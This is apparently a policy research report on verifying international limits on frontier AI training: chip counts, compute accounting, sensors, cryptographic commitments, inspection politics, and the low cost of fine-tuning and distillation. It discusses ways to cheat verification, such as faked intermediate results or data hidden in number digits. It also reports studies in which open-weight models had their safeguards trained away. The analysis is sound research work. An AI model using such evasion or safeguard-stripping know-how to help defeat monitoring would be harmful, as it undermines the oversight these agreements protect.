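Once inspectors know about a site, they can roughly estimate how much computing it does from its electricity use. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may catch only large violations. The table above suggests one reason, which is that sites differ in how much electricity they need for the same computing. Colossus 2 needs 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Horinger needs 2.1, so the same electricity could support about two and a half times as much computing at Colossus 2. Inspectors who knew only a site's electricity use would have to guess which chips it was running.

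Inspectors could do better by going inside the facility and counting the chips. Wasil and colleagues propose giving each chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the owner's inventory. They cite the tamper-evident seals that international inspectors already put on nuclear material as a precedent for such detailed hardware checks.

Counting a site's chips puts an upper limit on how much computation it can do. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a site with fewer than about 8,000 of them couldn't reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, even running nonstop at full speed. Inspectors could rule out such a site if they were sure it was working alone. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so an agreement might have to require monitoring of fairly small data centres.

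At the largest sites the limit is too high to be useful, because the owner has more than enough chips for a violation and inspectors need to know what those chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching sensors that record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Precise measurement might take one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

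Accurate measurement matters more as sites grow. If Colossus 2 spread the example run over 100 days alongside its other work, the run would use only about a tenth of the site's capacity, so a 10 per cent error in measuring the site's computing could hide the entire run. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computing.

### Identifying a prohibited run

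Even an exact total of a site's computation wouldn't show whether the site had violated a limit on individual runs. A site that had done 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have completed one prohibited run, completed ten smaller, permitted ones, or answered users' questions. Inspectors need to know how the owner divided that computation.

Inspectors of AI training would begin with a declaration, as chemical inspectors do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies renting out computing power would check for the notice before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible. The check would be weaker where a developer owned its data centre, since no separate company would ask for the notice.

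Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both describe ways to test the declarations afterwards, through what they call *compute accounting*. For training, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer declares each large job, including its code, its data and intermediate versions of the model.
2. Inspectors choose short segments of the job at random. They load the model as it stood at the start of a segment, run the declared code and data again, and see whether they get approximately the declared result.
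3. They add up the computing in the jobs they have verified and compare it with what the site's chips could have done.
4. If too little chip time remains for a prohibited run, the site passes.

Checking segments at random makes this practical. Suppose a tenth of the declared segments were false, and re-running a false segment always exposed it. Thirty checks would then have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an owner could still cheat by fabricating intermediate results that look right when inspectors re-run the segment, or by exaggerating how long an honest job took and using the spare time for something else. Sensors could help detect the exaggeration, because the declared job would look unnecessarily slow or the chips would use too much power for it. Baker and colleagues say that detecting fabricated results requires further tests, which researchers are still developing.

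Inspectors also need computers on which to re-run the work. These have to be secure enough for the developer to trust them with its secrets, and the inspectors have to trust the results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Verification may not require examining the computations themselves. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can reliably identify training when a state is trying to disguise it. They find it more promising to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. These chips could still send text to users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

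The comparison with chemical arms control is weakest on physical evidence. Chemical inspectors can test for traces of a banned agent, but a chip that has finished a prohibited run is physically the same as before. The evidence is in the owner's records and in the weights, which the owner can copy to a drive and take away.

Wasil and colleagues therefore think that inspectors will probably need activity logs from the chips themselves to detect unauthorised training. These logs are only useful if the chips' owner can't alter them, and there is little reason to trust current chips to prevent that. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Flaws in the hardware itself are hard to repair after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

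### What inspectors could use now

The methods differ a great deal in how soon anyone could use them.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, customs and financial records | Where large sites probably are | Yes, but a determined state could hide some sites |
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | The most computing a site could do | Yes, if the state grants access |
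| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any kind of violation | Yes, but reliability is uncertain |
| Power sensors on chips or racks | Roughly how much computing took place | Needs development and large-scale installation |
| Re-running declared work | Whether declared jobs took place as described | Needs trusted computers and better tests for fakes |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
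| Secure logs on the chips | In detail, what each chip did | Needs far better chip security and perhaps new chips |

A site's staff may be the best immediate source on what it was doing. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice or reveal a violation. But a secret project could use fewer and more loyal staff, and projects may need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering.

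The three main studies broadly agree about what is possible but differ in emphasis. Wasil and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside can plausibly find large infrastructure but is poor at detecting violations in software. Scher and Thiergart believe that, with enough political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. MIRI, the research institute that published their work, says in its *Summary* that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. But Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to verify that known chips aren't being used for a large run, and they expect the vast majority of their methods to need years of research.

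Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices that read the chips' traffic, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Until there is substantial progress, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers. All three studies assess designs largely on paper. The UN board found experts sharply divided about building verification into hardware for use between states. Optimists expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

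Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They chose this limit partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users and partly because small jobs fall within the margin of error. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 chips would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The step AllenAI used to improve its Llama model would take one of those chips about two weeks.

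## Would developers and states accept inspection of frontier training?

Inspectors can count chips and re-run samples of declared work only if a site's owner and its government let them in. Chemical companies agreed to inspections partly because their industry was mature and had few secrets left to protect. AI is a young field whose methods change quickly, and developers guard those methods closely. Frontier training may therefore resemble the chemical industry in size but biotechnology in how much confidential information an inspection would reveal.

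### What an inspection could give away

In AI, unlike at a chemical plant, the evidence inspectors need is often the information developers want to keep secret. In theory, the most informative check is to re-run parts of a declared training job, but that requires the files a competitor would want. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas a visitor to a chemical plant can't carry away the reactor.

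Less intrusive checks can also reveal sensitive information. According to Daley, a monitor checking that a training run stayed below a limit might ask for details such as the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they were and what passed between them. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

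Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, worry less about visits. They think an inspector who walked through a data centre without instruments would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector would see the layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the inspection is meant to check. But Daley counts the hardware and its connections among the things a rival could exploit. Both views could be right, since a defence ministry may object strongly to foreigners counting its chips even if a company doesn't. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors don't see it.

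A young industry's secrets have not always prevented inspections. Civil nuclear power was little more than a decade old in 1967, when governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the treaty for industrial espionage. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. Chemical inspections were easier to accept because the industry was mature, but this case suggests that a government can accept inspections of a young industry if it badly wants to reassure a rival.

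Inspections would be harder to agree on for AI than they were for nuclear technology, for two reasons. Nuclear plants were separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learned little about either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections also applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons, and some scholars think the superpowers coerced some of those states into joining. An agreement on frontier training would need to send inspectors into the United States and China, which nobody can coerce into joining.

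### Scoring a training cluster

Vaynman and Volpe did not score training clusters, but we can apply their six attributes to them. The first four attributes concern distinguishability, and the last two concern integration.

| Attribute | A frontier training cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Large and recognisable, but identical for military and civilian models | Low distinguishability |
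| Development pathways | The same chips and methods, and much the same pretraining data | Low distinguishability |
| Deployment patterns | One site can serve companies, spies and soldiers | Low distinguishability, though governments could change this |
| Conversion speed | The owner only has to load a different job | Low distinguishability |
| Range of uses | Very wide in the economy, and growing in armed forces | High civilian integration; military integration uncertain |
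| Marginal cost | Billions of dollars to build, but cheap to rent by the hour | Probably high integration |

Some of these scores are debatable. A cluster's size makes it easy to find but doesn't reveal its purpose. The same is true of a uranium enrichment plant, and Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear technology a low score for distinguishability.

Deployment patterns can change. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade the missiles were moving into underground silos, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections. Governments could likewise train military models only at separate, declared sites. This would help less than it did with rockets, because a government could still adapt a model trained at a civilian site for military use.

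AI computing may be highly integrated even though few organisations can afford a cluster, because cloud companies give many users cheap access to chips. Vaynman and Volpe score space technology as highly integrated after 1970, although satellites stayed expensive, partly because commercial services gave many users similar access.

A cluster has low distinguishability and high civilian integration. If its military integration is also high, it belongs in the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't tolerate them. If not, it has the same scores as both chemical technology and modern biotechnology, so we can't predict from the theory alone which precedent it would follow.

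These scores are based on the assumption that inspectors must distinguish military from civilian use. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the size of training runs wouldn't need to do this, but they would still enter the same building and might see the same secrets.

### The forecast for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect the tension between detection and disclosure to "doom the prospects for cooperation" on AI. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and that any sign of their purpose will be hidden in the source code. Inspectors would therefore need access to the systems' inner workings. States would refuse, because AI will be part of so many weapons and products that even a limited look at one algorithm could reveal something about other weapons and products.

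This forecast concerns military AI systems and their algorithms, not the clusters that train them. The historical data set behind it also excludes components, technologies that enhance other weapons, and means of production. According to the paper, most of these would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no agreement limits them. Including them would have seemed to support the theory, but states often had little to gain from limiting such technologies anyway. The paper calls AI an "enabling technology", so its forecast for AI goes beyond the kinds of case it tested, and applying the forecast to data centres goes further still.

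Nuclear technology, one of their own cases, gives some reason for optimism. They define it as the capacity to produce fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb. This is a means of production with both civilian and military uses, and states accepted intrusive inspections of it.

Their account of anti-satellite weapons is more discouraging. American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit these weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Both governments recognised the danger of an arms race, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans insisted that it wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing information about American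 space systems. All three attempts failed, even though the superpowers agreed on missile inspections in 1987.

A frontier cluster is a large, costly production site, like a nuclear plant, but it may serve as many military and civilian users as a satellite network. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies like AI, states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. Observers can detect an attack more easily than they can determine an algorithm's purpose, but only after the attack has done damage.

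### Daley's loop

Daley examines the problem using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of how chips were used, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would only reduce the risk of surprise, without stopping either side from developing AI.

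He argues that even this modest agreement could get caught in a loop:

1. The inspected state fears espionage, so it restricts what monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave the other state less certain that its rival is complying.
3. Politicians and officials in that state use the uncertainty to argue that verification is inadequate.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage.

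A tool that is good at detecting a prohibited training run is also likely to be good at extracting secrets from the same data. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a developer runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems might extract from data its rival has stored.

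Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

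To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement called *filterability*. Technical and institutional safeguards should let monitors separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what else they see would not be enough. Before relying on a monitoring method, the secretariat would have to test how much it leaks when used repeatedly or when its results are combined with other information.

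The loop isn't inevitable. The chemical treaty involved similar pressures, and its negotiators contained them with fixed thresholds, time limits on visits and rules about what a plant could conceal from inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty set an end date for its inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe think helped limit the disclosure of military secrets. Daley wants rival states to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He cites a group of scientists who worked on methods for detecting nuclear tests long before there was a comprehensive treaty. Their work took two decades, though, and he doubts AI diplomacy can wait that long.

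Filterability also can't give a state a reason to want the agreement. Daley acknowledges that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent would have little incentive to warn its rivals of anything. Harack and colleagues note that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained a strategically important weapon that had no substitute. If governments consider AI decisive, they will demand much more certainty, and therefore more access, than they did for biological weapons.

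### Who would do the inspecting?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the record of past inspections to ask what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need, setting aside whether such a treaty is politically achievable. Their data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate.

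The percentages would fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. The contrast is large, but the numbers are small and many of the mechanisms come from the same treaties. The study's explanation is still sensible. Two states can arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred would struggle, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. In the same data, international organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do.

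They propose a new agency with two layers and a special power to investigate:

- **A global monitoring network** would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as any data that companies volunteered.
- **On-site inspections** would follow up anomalies and requests from member states, with routine visits to the most important sites.
- **Automatic challenge inspections** would begin when the data showed a sufficiently suspicious pattern, without waiting for a government to accuse another.

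The automatic trigger addresses a weakness of the chemical treaty, under which no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. But it would also reduce a government's control over who enters its most sensitive sites. A false alarm could send foreign inspectors into a data centre doing lawful intelligence work, and governments that feared this might refuse to supply the data. States could not safely accept the proposal until it solved Daley's problem.

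The researchers also list three ways the comparison with earlier treaties falls short. One is that sarin has no civilian use, while AI chips have many. This contrast is slightly overstated, because chemical inspectors also monitor dual-use chemicals. They do this by counting tonnes, much as AI inspectors could measure the amount of computing. The difference matters more if a treaty requires inspectors to judge whether a model is dangerous.

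Pay is another difficulty. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits how long its staff can serve. An AI inspectorate would also face the risk that inspectors who had learned a developer's methods would soon leave to work for a competitor.

The third difference is how fast the technology changes. The chemical treaty's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. The researchers estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an agency would have to revise its procedures continually. Each revision could reopen the argument about access.

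### Checking files without reading them

Harack and colleagues offer the most detailed reply to the secrecy objection. They point out that earlier pessimists, including Vaynman and Volpe, did not consider technology that can check private data without revealing it. Their scheme relies on *cryptographic commitments*, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but if the owner later produces the file, a computer can confirm that it is the same one.

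Applied to a training run, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Both sides inspect the developer's data centre and confirm that it contains only the declared hardware. They add seals and sensors that would reveal tampering.
2. They set up a digital perimeter, a controlled boundary meant to ensure that no data can enter or leave unnoticed.
3. During training, the hardware produces commitments for the code, the data and the results. The other side receives these strings, while the files stay with the developer.
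4. Later, the developer sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
5. Computers there compare the files with the commitments. If the developer has swapped the real files for harmless ones, they won't match.
6. The other side's tests run on the real files. Both sides learn the results, neither sees the other's secrets, and the neutral centre deletes the files.

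There are two ways to produce the commitments. Some leading AI chips already have *confidential computing*, a set of features that protect data during processing and can confirm which code the chip ran. Using these features would be quicker, but both sides would have to trust the chip's own security. The other way is to add network devices that record commitments for the traffic between groups of chips. These devices could be simple enough for both sides to inspect, or to manufacture together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think such hardware might take as little as several months to develop and install, but they are uncertain how difficult, expensive and time-consuming the network version would be to use at scale. They suggest using both methods together, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

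The scheme tests the actual files, whereas a power sensor gives only indirect evidence of what the chips did. Inspectors on site would mostly check hardware, so the agency might need fewer highly paid AI engineers in the field. Developers might also find the scheme useful for showing that they comply with European or domestic law without handing over their data.

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes governments want such verification. No existing system achieves the whole verification design they propose, and the design applies only to rules that computers can test. It also can't by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This matters less for pretraining, which mostly runs on a fixed body of data, than for a model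 that browses the web as it works.

### Facing a hostile state

Under the scheme, inspectors would not have to read a developer's secrets to check them. That does not mean the secrets would be safe from a capable government.

Even yes-or-no results can reveal a lot. Suppose a rival knows only that a secret model has between one billion and ten trillion parameters. Ten well-chosen questions asking whether it has more than a given number would narrow the figure to within about 1 per cent. Stealing a large model's weights this way would take trillions of answers, but learning a valuable detail of the training method might take only a few dozen.

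The inspecting side needs to keep some of its tests secret, or the developer could prepare a model to pass them. The developer therefore can't protect itself by reading all the questions. Harack and colleagues suggest checking the tests to show that they measure what their owner claims and nothing else, though they accept that this check may never be perfect. A strict limit on the number of results would also help.

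Daley describes recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Engineers can therefore test filterability, but he cautions that success on separate tasks doesn't establish it for a whole system facing a state. He writes that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier computing can achieve it against such an adversary.

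Ordinary computer security may be the more urgent problem. According to Harack and colleagues, experts don't believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and fixing this will take years of intense work. The neutral data centre would be an especially attractive target because it would hold the most valuable files of rival states.

Verification equipment can also create new leaks. An attacker who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data from it, even with confidential computing on. Averages over longer periods are much safer, but they show less about what the chip was doing. The inspected side could also exploit weaknesses, for example by hiding information in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers to get it past the digital perimeter.

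Delaying the checks would protect developers, because their methods lose value as the field advances. Harack and colleagues would leave states to negotiate the length of the delay. But Daley points out that inspectors who discover a prohibited run only after its owner has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning. To give warning, they would have to check the work while it was under way, when its secrets were most valuable.

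States could more plausibly accept visits and chip counts in the near term, because these reveal the size of a site but not how its owner trains models. But at the largest data centres, a chip count can't rule out a prohibited run. The checks that could rule one out would require a government to trust equipment that nobody has yet tested against a determined state.

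## How small is fine-tuning?

A frontier data centre is hard to inspect because so much goes on inside it. Fine-tuning may leave inspectors with no site to inspect, because it can be done in a few hours on machines that anyone can rent. This is why the two-part claim compares fine-tuning with biotechnology. How much this matters depends on how far such a small job can raise a model's dangerous abilities.

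### What fine-tuning changes

To fine-tune a model, a developer needs its weights and a set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The training program runs the examples through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch, as in pretraining. In *full fine-tuning*, the program can adjust every weight, and it produces a new file as large as the original.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, as the standard way to fine-tune large models. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, and LoRA puts two thin grids beside each large one. Multiplying the thin grids together gives a grid of the full size, which the program adds to the original:

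**new weights = W + γBA**

Here W is the original grid, B and A are the thin ones, and γ is a fixed scaling number. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 1/256 as many. Only B and A change during training, so the result is a small file that is used with the original model.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and fell behind when a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. Models with equal scores can still differ. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weights with very different structures, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports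 that adapters keep a model closer to what it learned in pretraining. But somebody trying to get around an agreement would only need the adapter to work.

### Eight chips for an afternoon

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and train it on another 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million English words. The formula for training compute gives:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP pretraining run discussed earlier takes about twelve million times as much compute as the fine-tuning job. At the same useful speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, eight chips would finish the fine-tuning in just under four hours. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $60.

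Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing. During full fine-tuning, the program must store each weight, its next adjustment and a running record of earlier adjustments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* puts the total at about 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate our example needs 1,120 GB, while eight common 80 GB chips hold only 640 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a lower minimum of 560 GB, which would just fit. Whether fine-tuning fits on those chips depends on the software and on how precisely it stores the numbers.

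An adapter avoids the problem because the program needs those extra records only for the added weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter model at 145 GB, which two chips can hold. *LoRAFusion* (2025) likewise reports that memory use falls nearly eightfold.

The saving in computing is smaller. Thinking Machines calculates that training an adapter takes slightly more than two-thirds as many operations per token as full fine-tuning, because the program doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. But *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a test on a much smaller model in which adapters needed more training steps, so they used 85 to 95 per cent as much computing in total as full fine-tuning. The table applies these figures to the example.

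| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All 70 billion | Often under 1 per cent of that number |
| Computing | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.8 to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Memory | 560 to 1,120 GB | About 145 GB |
| 80 GB chips needed | 8 to 14 | 2 |
| Time on that many chips | 2 to 4 hours | 10 to 14 hours |
| Size of the resulting file | About 140 GB | Perhaps 0.1 GB |

The last figure is rough. Thinking Machines estimates that text holds about one bit of information per token and that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so 50 million added parameters could store the whole dataset.

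Real jobs can run more slowly than this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That is roughly a quarter of the speed assumed here. At that speed, the example would take eight chips about 14 hours and still cost under $250.

### What could an inspector see?

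Eight H100s draw about 12 kilowatts, including their share of the servers and cooling. The job would use about 45 kilowatt-hours, less than a full charge for many electric cars. It needs no special building, and the owner doesn't have to buy any chips. The world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents could complete about 12 million such jobs a day.

Any compute threshold low enough to catch this job would also catch a vast amount of legitimate fine-tuning, so no quantity of compute separates dangerous work from ordinary work, as a quantity of chemicals can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the reasons people fine-tune open-weight models, such as adapting them to neglected languages or specialised professions. The steps are the same whatever the purpose. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, named after the Thinking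 Machines article, gives simple instructions for carrying them out with public software.

The dataset is more revealing, as Hickey argued, but an inspector would have to know about the fine-tuning job and persuade its owner to hand over the data. Even an honest owner might not know the job's full effect. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

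Daley's multipurpose fermenter is a good comparison for the chips used in fine-tuning. In both cases the equipment is ordinary and has many uses, so an inspector can't infer the owner's intentions from its presence. If anything, the fermenter is easier to check, because an inspector can sample what is growing inside, which is impossible with chips.

The largest models are harder to modify. Tse and colleagues think the computing and expertise needed to run and fine-tune them confine the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, so just loading it would fill 25 of the 80 GB chips. That would stop most hobbyists but not states, which would be the parties to the agreement.

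### Fine-tuning on a developer's own servers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer sends training examples, and the developer's servers train the adapter and run the modified model. Thinking Machines notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory at once, which makes it practical to serve many customised versions together. Kellogg (2025) reports that the company sells adapter training over the internet through Tinker, its first product.

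Fine-tuning through a provider can leave records, because the provider receives the training data and can log who sent it and what the finished model produced. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a related case, in which Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. It could discover this use partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. The developer of an open-weight model would not have seen the same activity on a user's own hardware.

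An agreement could require providers to keep such records and let inspectors examine a sample. This would be useful against private groups and against governments using another country's service. It would be much less useful against a government that controlled the provider, because that government could order the company to leave certain jobs out of the records. Anyone who wanted to avoid the records could also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves.

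### Does fine-tuning add ability or expose it?

A fermenter can only multiply the organism put into it. Fine-tuning similarly starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. The case for monitoring pretraining depends on how much of a dangerous ability that model has before fine-tuning.

People can cheaply train the safeguards out of open-weight models, leaving whatever capabilities the models already had. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* counts more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories advertising models without safeguards.

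In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out how much further an attacker could go with gpt-oss-120b, a model the company was preparing to release. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and at least a million dollars for chip time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars would rent 500 chips for about six weeks, some 17,000 times the chip time in the example above. The researchers removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version, equipped with a web browser, on biology tasks and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

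The biology scores rose a lot. On one test of long written answers, the original model scored zero because it refused to reply, and the modified model beat the experts, who scored about 20 per cent. But the modified model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the lack of refusals and the use of a browser.

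The hacking version barely improved. Its gains on the hardest puzzles were within the margin of error, and it failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless the researchers gave it hints. It wasted time, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, all general weaknesses that training on hacking didn't fix. The researchers also tried small-scale distillation, training gpt-oss-120b on successful puzzle solutions from an internal forerunner of o3, but the model didn't improve. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither the biology version nor the hacking version had reached its "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

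OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but its researchers also had better training methods than most attackers would. They acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple. They think that putting back the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data might have produced further gains, but they didn't try it.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models, some on a full dataset and others on the same dataset without the 8 or 9 per cent of documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps. The fine-tuning text was only about 1/1,800 the size of the pretraining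 text, however, so more fine-tuning might have restored the missing knowledge. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats if the researchers supplied a document containing the answer.

Filtering held up less well in Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left a large class of viruses, including those that infect humans, out of the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing sequences. After less than one hour on a single H100, the model could predict sequences from a related species held back from fine-tuning as well as it predicted harmless ones from its original training. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the next larger biological group, fine-tuning helped much less, and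 in one of two cases it made no significant difference.

They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations. After 29 hours of H100 time, almost exactly as much as the 70-billion-parameter example needs, the average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. But applying a simple statistical method to the unmodified model's internal activity gave 0.159 on a similar test. The unmodified model already contained most of that information, even though its developers had tried to keep it out. Wei and colleagues describe the resulting ability as modest and not readily exploitable.

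Together, these experiments suggest that a small fine-tuning job works best when the model already has the ability, or one close to it, and that the job gets expensive when the model lacks the underlying knowledge. Thinking Machines' work on reinforcement learning supports this. The company estimates that common methods give the model about one bit of information per attempt, roughly whether it succeeded. In one experiment, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each came to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a body of knowledge, though it can be enough to teach a model to make better use of what it knows. In a larger experiment, models began to revisit their reasoning and check their own work.

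For the parties to an agreement, an ability that fine-tuning exposes is as dangerous as one it adds, but they can respond to the two differently. If fine-tuning mostly exposes existing abilities, a limit on pretraining can work, but only if it is low enough to keep dangerous abilities out of permitted models. Distillation can also add abilities from a stronger model, but these experiments include only one small test of it, and none of them covers the largest reinforcement learning runs.

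A limit also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and open-weight models keep improving. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, claims its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models at rebuilding software projects, though it still trails the best overall. The reassuring result for gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

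## How does distillation pass capability to smaller developers?

A small fine-tuning job works best when the model already has most of the ability the developer wants to bring out. Distillation can supply some of what is missing because it trains the model on examples from a stronger one. A developer that could never afford a frontier pretraining run can therefore get some of the benefit of another developer's run.

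### From teacher to student

Suppose a developer wants its model to write better software. It would typically:

1. **Collect prompts.** The developer gathers or generates a large number of programming tasks.
2. **Query the teacher.** It sends the tasks to a stronger model and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them.
3. **Filter the answers.** A program runs the teacher's code and discards whatever fails. For a maths problem it can compare the answer with a known solution, and for an essay another model can give a grade.
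4. **Train the student.** The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, as in other fine-tuning.

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that researchers like methods such as distillation that automatically generate a lot of good training data, because the amount of such data strongly affects how advanced a model becomes.

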